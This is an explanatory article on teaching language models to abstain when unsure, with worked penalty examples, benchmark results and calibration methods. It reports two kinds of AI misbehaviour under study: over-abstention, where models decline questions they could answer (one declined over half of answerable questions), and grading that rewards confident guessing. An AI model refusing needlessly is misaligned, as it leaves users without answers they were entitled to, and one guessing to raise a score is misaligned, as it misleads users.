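# Training AI Models to Abstain, and What Abstention Does to User Trust over Repeated Use

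## What abstention is and what it is meant to achieve

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, will answer almost any question, and some of their answers are false. Researchers use the word "hallucination" for a false statement that a model presents as fact. A model can reduce hallucinations by abstaining, which means giving no answer when it lacks the knowledge or confidence to give a reliable one. Developers who train a model to abstain hope that it will mislead people less often and that people will have better reason to believe the answers it does give.

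Abstention comes in degrees. Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Know Your Limits*, a survey of the research, give the German director Christoph Schlingensief as an example of a person about whom a model may know little. A user who asks for his date and place of birth might get any of these replies:

- "I don't know."
- "I think he was born in Oberhausen in 1960, but I'm not certain."
- "He was born in Oberhausen. I don't know the date."

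A flat "I don't know" is full abstention. A hedged reply gives an answer but expresses doubt about it, and a partial reply answers part of the question and abstains on the rest. Researchers disagree about which of these count as abstention. Wen and colleagues treat abstention as a spectrum that includes expressions of uncertainty. *RefusalBench* (2025), which tests models that answer from supplied documents, separates the decision to answer or abstain from the confidence a model states. This separation makes counting easier, because a hedged reply that gives the wrong answer is still counted as wrong.

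### Abstention and safety refusal

In a *safety refusal*, by contrast, the model declines because fulfilling the request could do harm or break a policy, whether or not it has the information. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses pairs of requests to show the difference. One template is "How can I find the phone number for [target]?" A fictional person has no number to give, while the number of a real, sensitive target may well exist but should not be shared.

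Another pair starts from an example in OpenAI's (2025) Model Spec, which describes how the company's models should behave. A user asks for the MD5 hash, a kind of fingerprint that a short program can compute from any text, of the word "gremlin". The Model Spec recommends that the model say it is unsure and point the user to a tool. A second, hypothetical user pastes in a hash from a stranger's account and asks for the password behind it, which the model should refuse for safety reasons. With a suitable tool, the model should answer the first user, whereas a better password-cracking tool would, if anything, make it more important to refuse the second.

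Refusals for lack of knowledge and refusals on safety grounds can read identically, and they also partly resemble each other inside the model. Son and colleagues assembled 213 sets of four prompts. Each set had one request a model should decline because it lacks the knowledge, one it should decline for safety, and a nearly identical harmless version of each. They recorded six models' internal activations (the numbers a model computes as it processes a prompt) and measured how these shifted between each request and its harmless version. The shifts for the two kinds of refusal pointed in similar directions, with a peak similarity of 0.70 to 0.79, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. But a simple classifier trained to detect safety refusals also detected knowledge-based ones with 80–86% accuracy, while one trained on knowledge-based refusals detected safety refusals with only 58–63%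 accuracy, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

So safety refusal and abstention overlap but are not interchangeable, and training can make them interfere with each other. General ability dropped substantially when the researchers taught their models safety refusals first and abstention afterwards, but the reverse order largely preserved it. The models were small, with seven to nine billion parameters, and the figures cover only the 213 sets in which all six models declined and answered as intended.

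Research on users often groups together cases where a model cannot answer and cases where it should not. Wester, Schrills and colleagues (2024), in *As an AI language model, I cannot*, ran one study on technical limitations and another on policy restrictions, and called both "denials". *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) has a section headed "LLM Abstention and Refusal" that defines refusals purely in terms of safety and ethics. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, studied missing knowledge in their experiment, but they base their claim that users dislike refusals partly on a study of ethics-based ones. von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues (2024), in *Cannot or Should Not?*, complain that catalogues of refusals often list only what a model should not do and leave out what it cannot do.

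Mixing refusals given for different reasons matters if people react to the reason as well as to the missing answer. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, sort refusals by the reason the model gives (inability, policy or ethics) and suggest that the reason may affect whether users distrust the model, change their behaviour or just rephrase. They analysed models' replies and did not test this on users. If they are right, we can infer little about people who got an "I don't know" from a finding about people who got a lecture on ethics.

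Wen and colleagues use "abstention" for both safety refusals and abstention in the narrow sense, for lack of knowledge or confidence. They define it as refusing to answer a query, and base the decision on three values from 0 to 1: $a(x)$, how answerable the question $x$ is; $c(x,y)$, the model's confidence in its response $y$; and $h$, how well the question and the response fit human values. The system abstains fully if any value is 0 and answers fully if all are 1. In between, the designer chooses how to combine them, for instance with a weighted average or a cut-off. The value $h$ accounts for safety refusals, while abstention in the narrow sense depends only on $a$ and $c$.

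The survey also adopts from earlier work a list of five kinds of *abstention expression*, the words that convey that a model has abstained. In these the model:

1. says that it cannot assist;
2. refutes the question;
3. offers several perspectives without preferring one;
4. perceives a risk and answers cautiously, with a disclaimer;
5. declines to give a concrete answer for lack of knowledge or certainty.

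The list describes how responses are worded, which is a poor guide to why a model abstains. A model could say "I can't assist with that" because it lacks a fact or because it isn't allowed to share one. Refuting the question is also an awkward fit for the list. *Broadening the scope of noncompliance*, a post from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), includes the example "Name Earth's two moons", and a model that replies that Earth has only one has shown that it knows the relevant fact.

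### Four outcomes and their costs

Leaving safety refusals aside, an exchange about a factual question can end in four ways.

| Outcome | What happened | Cost to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | The model answered correctly | None, apart from any time spent checking |
| Wrong answer | The model answered incorrectly | Whatever follows from believing it |
| Justified abstention | The model declined and would have been wrong | The effort of looking elsewhere |
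| Needless abstention | The model declined and would have been right | The same effort, for an answer the model could have given |

Of the possible outcomes, a wrong answer varies most in its consequences, which can range from minor embarrassment to serious physical harm, according to OpenAI's Model Spec. The Model Spec ranks replies from best to worst: confident right answer, hedged right answer, no answer, hedged wrong answer, confident wrong answer. A rule for when to abstain also has to account for how much worse one reply is than another, because the worse an error is compared with a non-answer, the surer the model should be before it answers.

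A user cannot tell a justified abstention from a needless one, because the difference depends on an answer the model never gave. Testers have trouble with this too. Wen and colleagues use a table that compares what the model did with a human label for whether it should have abstained, and they count an abstention as needless whenever the label is "answer". But the model might have got the question wrong even though it was answerable. To find out, a tester has to make the model answer anyway.

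SimpleQA is a set of short factual questions on which every reply counts as correct, incorrect or not attempted. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA*, a model should ideally answer as many questions as possible while giving few incorrect answers. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares the results of two of the company's models from that year. The older model, o4-mini, abstained on 1% of the questions, got 24% right and got 75% wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52%, got 22% right and got 26% wrong, so it ranks below o4-mini on a leaderboard that counts only right answers.

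If the two models had known roughly the same facts, the extra abstentions would have removed 49 percentage points of errors and only two points of right answers, so nearly all of them would have been justified. But they are different models, so this is a guess. The newer model was still wrong on more than half of the questions it answered (26 out of every 48). A model can also abstain far too often. Nahar and colleagues cite a test called HalluLens, in which Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct had the lowest hallucination rate on one task, counting only the answers it attempted, but declined 56.77% of the answerable questions.

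### How models learn to answer or abstain

Training begins with *pretraining*, in which a model learns to predict the next word across huge amounts of text. Statements in that text aren't labeled as true or false. OpenAI explains that spelling and matching brackets follow consistent patterns, so errors in them disappear as models grow. A person's birthday follows no pattern, and a model that has rarely or never seen it can still produce a plausible-looking date. Wen and colleagues found no research on abstention at this stage as of 2024.

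In *supervised fine-tuning*, developers train the model on example requests paired with good replies, written by people or other models, so that it becomes more likely to give such replies. To teach abstention, they can pair questions the model gets wrong with "I don't know". Wen and colleagues report several studies in which this method led to *over-abstention*, meaning that the model abstained on questions it would have answered correctly.

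*Reinforcement learning* trains a model using scores instead of example replies to copy. The model writes an answer, a scoring system rates it, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the scores come indirectly from people. Users or paid raters might choose between two answers or click a thumbs-up. A second model, the *reward model*, learns to predict these ratings, and its predictions guide the training. (A variant called direct preference optimization skips the reward model and trains on the choices themselves.) Where an answer can be checked, as with a sum or a piece of code, a program can score it without human judgment. In both cases, the scores affect whether the model learns to say "I don't know". If abstentions and wrong answers both score zero, guessing can raise the model's score but never lower it. In OpenAI's example,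 a random guess at someone's birthday has a 1-in-365 chance of scoring a point, while an abstention has no chance.

### Calibration, trust and reliance

To abstain at the right moments, a model needs some estimate of how likely its answer is to be right. *Calibration* is the agreement between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. When a well-calibrated model is 80% confident, it is correct about 80% of the time. A model can be calibrated without being accurate. In OpenAI's example, a small model that knows no Māori can safely say so every time, while a model that knows a little has to work out which questions it can handle. Calibration is also not enough for deciding when to abstain. A model that gets 22% of questions right and gives every answer 22% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but to help it choose which questions to answer, its confidence would have to be higher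 on the ones it gets right. Wen and colleagues report that the confidence models express in words tends to be too high, and that the probabilities they compute internally may also be inaccurate.

*Trust* is a user's belief that the system will serve them well, which researchers usually measure with a questionnaire or a bet. *Reliance* is what users do with the answers, such as adopting or checking them. The two don't always match. Someone short of time may paste in an answer they only half believe, and a nurse may double-check a dose from a system he trusts because the hospital requires it. In the standard account, a 2004 review of research on automation, John Lee and Katrina See argued that trust should match what a system can do. *The User-In-Context Framework* (Fabes, Martin and Costanzo, 2026) summarises their view that trust depends on what the automation does, how it works and why its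 designers built it, and that it changes with experience. Trusting a system too much or too little causes problems. Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley (1997), also cited by Fabes and colleagues, distinguished misuse, where people rely on a system beyond its competence, from disuse, where they neglect a capable one.

Much of this theory concerned machines with limited tasks and easily measured output. A chatbot takes questions on any subject, and its reliability can differ sharply between questions, so no single level of trust fits all its answers. Well-placed abstention would ease that problem by showing users many of the questions on which the model is unreliable.

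Users notice the drawback of abstention before they can notice its benefit. A user who gets an abstention is immediately left without an answer. A false answer can settle the question in the user's mind right away, as Nahar and colleagues point out, and participants in their experiment were more satisfied with false answers than with non-answers. The benefit of abstaining is an avoided error, which nobody sees. It shows up only as a lower share of errors among the remaining answers, and a user can notice that only after getting many answers and finding out which were right.

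## Deciding when a model should decline to answer

A model that can estimate its chance of being right still needs a rule for turning the estimate into a decision. The usual rule comes from a scoring scheme in which a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses λ points. The number λ (lambda) is the *error penalty*. An answer with probability $p$ of being right has probability $1-p$ of being wrong, so on average it scores

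$$p - \lambda(1-p).$$

An abstention always scores 0. Answering therefore pays only if this average is above zero, which happens when

$$p > \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}.$$

The right-hand side is the *confidence threshold*. With no penalty, the threshold is 0% and the model should answer everything. A penalty of 1 gives a threshold of 50%, a penalty of 3 gives 75%, and a penalty of 9 gives 90%.

The engineer C. K. Chow worked out a version of this rule in 1957 for machines that read printed characters, which could reject an unclear letter instead of guessing. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, showed how the machine's errors depend on its rejections. Raising the threshold just past 70% rejects cases that each have a 30% chance of error, so it avoids about three errors for every ten new rejections. If the machine's probabilities are accurate, adding up such steps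 gives the error rate at any threshold without anyone marking its answers.

### A batch of 100 questions

Suppose a model faces 100 questions. It is 95% confident on 50 of them, 70% confident on 30 and 30% confident on the other 20. It is also perfectly calibrated, so these percentages are the shares it would get right. (The half-questions below are averages over many such batches.)

| Confidence | Questions | Right if answered | Wrong if answered |
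|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 50 | 47.5 | 2.5 |
| 70% | 30 | 21 | 9 |
| 30% | 20 | 6 | 14 |
| Total | 100 | 74.5 | 25.5 |

The best policy depends on the penalty:

| Questions answered | Score at λ = 0 | Score at λ = 1 | Score at λ = 3 | Score at λ = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | **74.5** | 49 | −2 | −155 |
| The 80 with at least 70% confidence | 68.5 | **57** | 34 | −35 |
| The 50 with 95% confidence | 47.5 | 45 | **40** | **25** |

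At λ = 1 the threshold is 50%, so the model should skip only the last 20 questions. At λ = 3 the threshold is 75%, so it should also skip the middle 30. If it answered every question at λ = 3, it would get almost three quarters of them right but score −2, slightly worse than if it had skipped them all.

The best policy at λ = 3 also produces many needless abstentions. Of the 50 questions the model declines, it would have got 27 right and 23 wrong. Declining them is still better than answering them all, because errors are penalized so heavily that the 23 wrong answers would outweigh the 27 right ones. A tester who made the model answer those questions might still conclude that it was too cautious. Any threshold causes some over-abstention unless the model can tell exactly which of its answers are right.

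### The risk–coverage curve

In *selective prediction*, a model answers some questions and abstains on the rest. Its *coverage* is the share of questions it answers, and its *selective risk* is the share of those answers that are wrong. A model can usually make its answers more reliable by giving fewer of them. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010) named this the risk–coverage trade-off in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*.

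To draw the curve, a tester has the model answer every question and state its confidence, then ranks the answers by confidence, highest first. The tester calculates the selective risk for the top answer, then for the top two, and so on down the list, and plots each result against coverage. In the batch of 100, selective risk stays at 5% until coverage reaches 50%, then rises to 14.4% at 80% coverage and 25.5% at full coverage.

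A lower curve is better. Better confidence estimates can change the curve's shape but not its right-hand end, which is the error rate when the model answers everything. If the model's confidence were unrelated to its accuracy, the curve for this batch would be flat at 25.5%. If the model were more confident in every right answer than in any wrong one, the curve would stay at zero until 74.5% coverage and then rise.

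Someone still has to choose a point on the curve, and setting a penalty is one way to do it. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) describes another, which is to cap the selective risk and answer as many questions as the cap allows. With a cap of 10%, the model in the example could answer the 50 easiest questions and 12 of the middle 30, for a selective risk of 9.8%. Each of those 12 answers has a 30% chance of being wrong, and the cap allows them only because the easy questions bring down the average. This might suit a hospital that has to report an overall error rate, but a patient with one of the 12 questions has more reason to prefer a penalty, because the model would then decide whether to answer based on that question's own chance of error.

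Coverage and selective risk also determine the score. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, rescale the points so that with a threshold τ, a right answer earns $1-\tau$ and a wrong one loses $\tau$. The threshold stays the same, and the average score per question becomes

$$\text{coverage} \times (1 - \text{selective risk} - \tau).$$

A model does better than it would by abstaining on every question only if the accuracy of the answers it gives is higher than the threshold. At λ = 3 the threshold is 75%, so answering the whole batch with 74.5% accuracy is slightly worse than abstaining.

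### Why right/wrong grading rewards guessing

Most tests of language models set λ at zero, counting right answers and treating everything else as failure. *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a 2025 preprint by Adam Kalai and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech, argues that this grading helps hallucinations persist. *Nature* published a revised version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026).

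Kalai and colleagues prove that under such grading, a guess can raise a model's score but never lower it. This holds for every model, including one that searches the web but doesn't find enough to settle the question.

The argument also covers where the false statements come from. Kalai and colleagues compare producing a true statement with judging whether a given statement is valid. Any language model can act as a judge if one counts a statement as valid whenever the model gives it more than a certain probability. They prove that

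$$\text{error rate} \ge 2 \times \text{misjudgement rate} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta,$$

where the misjudgement rate comes from a test that is half valid statements and half errors. $|V|$ and $|E|$ are the numbers of possible valid and erroneous statements, and δ is a measure of miscalibration that pretraining tends to keep small. For birthdays there are 364 wrong dates for every right one, so the fraction is small too. A judge has no pattern to go on with a birthday it has never seen, so it will often misjudge, and the model will often generate errors. In a simplified setting, the share of false answers is at least roughly the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of birthdays appear once, a model fresh from pretraining should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach it to abstain on them, but under right/wrong grading that would lower its score.

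The researchers examined ten benchmarks from four prominent leaderboards as they stood in June 2025. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know". One of these was SWE-bench, in which a model repairs software and gets the same score for saying it can't as for a repair that doesn't work. The exception was WildBench, where a language model grades replies to real users' requests on a ten-point scale. Its instructions give 3 or 4 to a reply that doesn't help the user and 5 or 6 to a "fair" reply that may contain hallucinations, so an honest "I don't know" might still score lower than a false answer. The ten benchmarks aren't a random sample, and the wider collection behind one of the leaderboards includes tests where "I don't know" is the correct answer. But developers often quote results from these ten when they release a model.

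In the SimpleQA comparison described earlier, o4-mini ranked just above gpt-5-thinking-mini on right answers alone. Any penalty above about 0.04 points per error would reverse that order. For the *Nature* paper the researchers ran o4-mini and GPT-5-mini on the test again, with somewhat different results, and then added an instruction to guess when unsure:

| Model and instruction | Right | Wrong | No answer |
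|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, question only | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, question only | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

When both models were guessing, GPT-5-mini got slightly more questions right, so it had looked less knowledgeable only because it had abstained more. The instruction raised the share of questions it answered by nearly 62 percentage points, of which about 56 were wrong and 6 right. Roughly nine in ten of its abstentions were therefore justified. Because this compares a model with itself, it is firmer evidence than a comparison between two different models. The answers GPT-5-mini gave without the instruction were still poor. At λ = 1, that result works out at −4.8 points per 100 questions, which is far better than o4-mini's −56.2 but worse than declining every question.

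Kalai and colleagues want the main benchmarks to change, because a few extra hallucination tests would carry little weight against the scores that everyone watches. They propose *open rubrics*, meaning questions that state how the tester will score errors and abstentions. A model could then guess when told that guessing is free and hold back when told that it isn't, as students do in exams with negative marking. (The preprint gives the penalty for a 75% threshold as 2, a slip, since its own formula gives 3.)

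The researchers tested the idea with a simple method for reducing hallucinations, in which a model answers a question twice and abstains if the two answers disagree. On ordinary SimpleQA questions, the method reduced four leading models' errors but also their accuracy, which fell from 49% to 42% for GPT-5. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the method. With open rubrics, it raised all four models' scores at penalties of 1, 3 and 9. The researchers also report a gain at zero penalty, but for that test they changed the method so that the model picked the better of its two answers and never abstained.

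### Objections to the argument

The proof shows which behavior gets the best score, but not how much of the hallucination in real models comes from developers optimizing for that score. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that Kalai and colleagues name two causes, missing knowledge and the incentive to guess, without separating them by experiment. The SimpleQA results suggest that leaderboards aren't the only influence on what developers release. OpenAI released a newer model that abstained on more than half the questions and was less accurate than an older one, at a time when most leaderboards rewarded guessing.

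*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) presents the argument alongside two other explanations for hallucination. One is that human raters prefer answers that agree with them, so training on their ratings can reward falsehoods regardless of the benchmarks. The other is a 2024 proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can avoid hallucination on every possible input. The OpenAI preprint disputes that hallucination is inevitable, giving the example of a program that answers a fixed list of questions, uses a calculator, and says "I don't know" to everything else. Such a program never hallucinates. The disagreement is largely about definitions, since Xu and colleagues count any departure from the correct output as hallucination, including "I don't know".

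A more practical objection is that users won't tolerate frequent abstention. In Live Science's *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT tomorrow*, Wei Xing argues that users would quickly leave a chatbot that said "I don't know" to even 30% of their queries. Xing compares this with an air-quality project in Salt Lake City, where people engaged less with displays that flagged uncertain readings. He also notes that estimating confidence takes extra computation, which may be worthwhile in medicine or finance but too expensive in a free chatbot. The agreement check above, for example, requires generating two answers and comparing them, while an ordinary reply requires only one answer.

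Abstaining does leave users with fewer answers, but the 30% figure is poorly supported. Xing calls it a conservative estimate based on the preprint's analysis, but the closest figure in the preprint is the 20% of birthdays, a hypothetical example about models that have had only pretraining. The number of non-answers also depends on the penalty, λ. In the batch of 100 questions, any λ below about 0.43 puts the threshold under 30%, so the model answers everything. A chatbot for casual use could have a low penalty and a medical one a high penalty. An anecdote about air quality isn't enough to establish whether users would leave, which would take experiments with users.

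### Choosing the penalty

The penalty is the harm of a wrong answer divided by the benefit of a right one, with both measured against getting no answer. If $R$, $A$ and $W$ are the values to the user of a right answer, an abstention and a wrong answer, then

$$\lambda = \frac{A-W}{R-A}.$$

The value of an abstention, $A$, depends on what the user can do next, and is higher if the user has a good alternative. The user then loses less when the model abstains and more when it answers wrongly, so λ goes up.

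Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, suggest λ = 1 for homework help, which gives a threshold of 50%, and λ = 100 for medical diagnosis, which gives about 99%. The homework threshold looks reasonable for a student who will check the answer and loses a mark at worst. The medical threshold would make the model in the example decline all 100 questions, because even its best group reaches only 95%. Mohamadi and colleagues offer both λ values as illustrations and don't derive them from measured harms.

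In medicine, a very high penalty λ makes most sense when a doctor is waiting to take over. *Selective prediction-set models with coverage rate guarantees* describes such a system, in which a model gives guidance on easy cases and passes difficult ones to a clinician. An abstention does more harm to someone with a feverish child and no doctor within reach, so λ should be lower there. A single λ also penalises all wrong answers equally, although sending a healthy patient to hospital is usually less harmful than telling a sick one to stay at home.

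Legal questions vary just as much. A lawyer who asks for relevant cases can look each one up and lose only a few minutes to a false lead, but a tenant who asks how long they have to appeal against an eviction may lose their home if the answer is wrong. Mohamadi and colleagues include the effort of checking an answer in the penalty λ, and by that reasoning the tenant's question needs a much higher penalty than the lawyer's.

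Who chooses the threshold matters little for a benchmark. The OpenAI preprint says thresholds could even be random as long as each question states its own, since the aim is to see whether a model adjusts. In real use, the people who set the threshold often don't know the stakes. Users know how much an error would harm them, but as Kalai and colleagues concede, they rarely state a threshold. Developers can't see most users' stakes, and a company that fears losing customers has a reason to keep λ low. A hospital or law firm that builds a service on a model at least knows what the service is for. It would be sensible for the developer to set a moderate default and for the organization running the service to raise it where errors are dangerous. Users could still ask for a best guess, labeled as one.

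That arrangement works only if the model responds to the penalty it is given. Mohamadi and colleagues told 11 leading models that they would lose points for a wrong answer, with penalties ranging from 1 to 100 points. On mathematics, medical and science questions, the models typically abstained less than 1% of the time. Kalai and colleagues used different questions and found that the four models they tested did abstain more as the stated threshold rose. Developers can include the penalty in the training reward or apply the threshold outside the model. In one of the systems that Terven and colleagues built, the model proposes an answer, a separate step estimates the chance that it is right, and the system shows it only if the estimate is above the threshold. An operator can then change the threshold without retraining anything.

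### When the confidence is wrong

The rule requires the true value of $p$, but in practice the model has only an estimate. In the batch of 100 questions at λ = 3, the right policy scores 40. If the model assigns 80% confidence to the questions it gets right 70% of the time, it answers those too and its score falls to 34. If it is also overconfident on the hardest 20 questions, it answers everything and scores −2. Underconfidence can lower the score by a similar amount. A model that assigns 70% confidence to its best 50 questions, and no more than that to the others, abstains on the whole batch and scores 0.

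A wrong decision about whether to answer a question loses an average of $(1+\lambda)\,|p-t|$ points, where $p$ is the true probability of success and $t$ is the threshold for answering. Answering a question with a 70% chance of success loses an average of 0.2 points when the penalty λ is 3, but 2 points when it is 9. Models therefore need the best calibration in uses with high penalties, where errors do the most damage.

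Some miscalibration is easy to correct. If a model is too confident overall but still gives higher confidence to the answers more likely to be right, its risk–coverage curve doesn't change, and a tester can grade a sample of answers and adjust the threshold accordingly. If a model is more overconfident in one subject than another, a single threshold lets through too many errors in the first subject or blocks too many good answers in the second. If it is as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones, no threshold will separate them.

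Training after pretraining can worsen a model's calibration. The preprint from OpenAI reproduces a 2023 result in which GPT-4's confidence on multiple-choice questions matched its accuracy well after pretraining but much less well after reinforcement learning. Newer models are still overconfident. In the open-rubric experiment by Kalai and colleagues, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9 when they answered without the agreement check. Of the answers they chose to give, fewer than 75% were right at a penalty of 3 and fewer than 90% at a penalty of 9, although they had instructions for avoiding a negative score.

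Adjusting a model's confidence scores using one set of questions may not help with another. Terven and colleagues adjusted Qwen3-14B's confidence scores using 500 trivia questions from TriviaQA, and also trained a separate selector to judge its answers. They then applied both, unchanged, to 500 short factual questions from NQ-Open. Averaged over thresholds of 65% and 85%, both methods scored below zero, so the system would have done better by declining every question. The automatic grader accepted only listed wordings and may have marked some right answers as wrong. Even so, a threshold chosen by testing a model on one kind of question may not hold for the questions users ask.

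## Training abstention from examples and confidence labels

A developer can apply a confidence threshold for abstaining either before or after training. In the first case, the developer picks out the questions the model should decline and fine-tunes it on replies that decline them. In the second, the developer trains the model to state how likely its answer is to be right, and someone then sets a cut-off for that number. Both approaches need a record of which questions the model being trained gets right, because a question that is too hard for a small model may be easy for a large one.

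### From sampled answers to training examples

"What field does Lee Alvin DuBridge work in?" is one of the questions that Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023), in *R-Tuning*, put to their models. The answer is physics, but a model with ordinary fine-tuning replied "Music". Suppose a developer uses the question for training instead. (The counts below are invented.)

1. *Sample.* The model answers the question ten times, with some randomness so that its answers can differ. It gives "music" four times, "physics" three times and "law" three times.
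2. *Check.* A program compares each answer with the reference answer and finds three of the ten right.
3. *Label.* The developer compares this 30% with a threshold. If the threshold is 50%, the question counts as unknown to this model.
4. *Write the target reply.* The developer pairs the question with "I don't know". If the model had been right eight times, the target would have been "Physics".
5. *Fine-tune.* The developer trains the model on thousands of such pairs, hoping that it will also decline new questions of the kind it tends to get wrong.

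Two papers from late 2023 set the pattern for this work. Zhang and colleagues took only one answer from the model per question. They kept the reference answer as the training target even when the model had answered wrongly, and added a follow-up question asking whether the model was sure. The target for the follow-up was "I am sure" if the model's own answer had been right and "I am unsure" if not. In a second version, they replaced the reference answers to questions the model had got wrong with expressions such as "It is not known".

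Yang, Chern and colleagues (2023) sampled ten answers to each question and compared several kinds of training target in *Alignment for Honesty*. The first used a fixed threshold on the share of correct answers to separate known questions from unknown ones, and the model learned to answer the known ones and apologize for not answering the rest. A second added a statement of confidence to the answers, so a model that named George Washington as the first US president in nine of ten samples would learn to say it was about 90% confident. A third turned every sample into its own training example, with an apology in place of each wrong answer. If the model correctly answered "physics" to the DuBridge question in three of ten samples, the question would appear three times with that answer and seven times with an apology.

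Choosing a label threshold also sets an error penalty. Yang and colleagues counted a question as known if at least one of ten sampled answers was right, and a 10% threshold corresponds to λ = 1/9. In the batch of 100 questions from the previous section, this rule would count about 19 of the 20 hardest as known, assuming each sampled answer is right with the probability given for its question. The model would then see almost no examples of abstention.

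Small samples also mislabel questions near the threshold. At λ = 3 the threshold is 75%, so the 30 questions with 70% confidence should all count as unknown. But 11 or 12 of them would get at least eight right answers out of ten by luck and count as known. With a single sample per question, 21 of the 30 would count as known and nine as unknown, although the model is equally likely to be right about each.

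Yang and colleagues trained Llama-2-Chat-13B on 8,000 TriviaQA questions and tested it on other questions from the same dataset. Before training, it got 73.7% right and never abstained. The table's second column covers questions the model didn't answer correctly either before or after training, and the third covers those it answered correctly before training.

| Method | Abstained on questions it couldn't answer | Over-abstention | Accuracy |
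|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction only, no training | 33.8% | 12.5% | 64.7% |
| Fixed threshold | 47.7% | 9.9% | 71.3% |
| Confidence stated in words | 58.9% | 10.7% | 73.3% |
| One example per sample | 67.7% | 15.9% | 68.9% |

Training worked better than telling the model it could decline. It also did little harm to performance on other tasks. On requests such as summaries and creative writing, GPT-4 rated two of the trained models 8.61 and 8.56 out of 10, compared with 8.62 for the original. But even the most cautious version gave a wrong answer to about a third of the questions it couldn't answer.

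Zhang and colleagues' results show more clearly how caution reduces the number of right answers. With the replacement version, LLaMA-13B answered 44% of a set of factual questions and got 87% of those right. After ordinary fine-tuning on all the reference answers, the same model answered every question and got 66.5% right. Per 100 questions, the abstaining model gave 38.3 right answers and 5.7 wrong ones, compared with 66.5 and 33.5 for the fine-tuned one. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses λ points, both would score about 33 at λ = 1, so abstention training would not help. At λ = 3, the abstaining model would score 21 and the fine-tuned one −34.

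### Teaching a model to state a probability

In *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) trained GPT-3 to state its confidence in its answers to arithmetic problems. They divided the problems into narrow types, such as addition with a given number of digits, and had GPT-3 answer 100 of each. They used the share it got right as the confidence label for every answer of that type. GPT-3 then learned to write the label after its answer, either as a percentage or as one of five words.

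Researchers commonly judge such statements with two measures. The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the result, with a right answer counting as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better. Here are five answers:

| Answer | Stated confidence | Result | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | Right | 0.01 |
| B | 90% | Right | 0.01 |
| C | 60% | Right | 0.16 |
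| D | 60% | Wrong | 0.36 |
| E | 20% | Wrong | 0.04 |

The squared differences add up to 0.58, so the Brier score is 0.58 / 5 = 0.116.

*Expected calibration error* (ECE) groups answers with similar confidence and compares each group's average confidence with its accuracy:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_j \frac{n_j}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_j - \text{confidence}_j\bigr|,$$

where $n_j$ is the number of answers in group $j$ and $N$ is the total. For the five answers, this gives

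$$\tfrac{2}{5}|1-0.9| + \tfrac{2}{5}|0.5-0.6| + \tfrac{1}{5}|0-0.2| = 0.12.$$

If the model had stated 60% confidence in all five answers, its ECE would be zero, because three of the five are right. But its Brier score would rise to 0.24, because that score also depends on how well the model separates right answers from wrong ones. A low ECE alone is therefore weak evidence that training has worked.

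Lin and colleagues trained GPT-3 to state its confidence on addition and subtraction problems, then tested it on other kinds of problems. On questions with several correct answers, such as naming a prime below 208, its Brier score (lower is better) was 0.220, compared with 0.341 for a baseline that always used the single confidence level that worked best on the training problems. On multiplication and division, the model scored 0.155 and the baseline 0.153, so training brought no benefit there.

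Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, labeled individual answers instead of types of question. A model answered questions from many subjects, and a stronger model graded the open-ended answers. The researchers then fine-tuned a small set of added weights so that the model would predict whether an answer was right when shown the question and its answer. The probability it gave to "yes" served as its confidence. About 1,000 graded answers were enough to beat simpler methods, and the gains from adding more shrank after about 5,000. Penalizing the model for drifting from its original predictions lowered the average expected calibration error (ECE) from 29.9% to 10.8%.

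This method judges an answer after the model has produced it. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) describes a different goal, which is for the model to state its confidence before it answers. The target for that confidence is the model's expected accuracy over all the answers it might give, which the ten samples in the DuBridge example estimate.

Longer replies are harder, because one paragraph can contain a dozen claims that deserve different levels of confidence. In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, Band, Li and colleagues (2024) had Llama 2 7B write many paragraphs on the same topic. Another model merged them into one paragraph and worded each claim according to how often it had appeared. If 90% of the paragraphs gave one answer and 5% gave another, the merged version would state the first with high confidence and mention the second as a possibility.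 The researchers fine-tuned Llama on these merged paragraphs, then trained it further with reinforcement learning.

Band and colleagues tested the result by asking readers, both people and simulated ones, to estimate the answers to related questions from the text alone. Those estimates were better calibrated than estimates based on text from a model trained only for accuracy, and the text was at least as accurate. The model was trained on trivia, but the improvement carried over to science questions and to biographies of 500 people. Band and colleagues acknowledge that some of the gain in accuracy on the biographies probably came from vaguer claims. In one biography, the model was "certain" that the racing-car designer Rory Byrne had profoundly influenced Formula 1, a claim that is hard to get wrong and gives the reader little information.

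### Stale and conflicting labels

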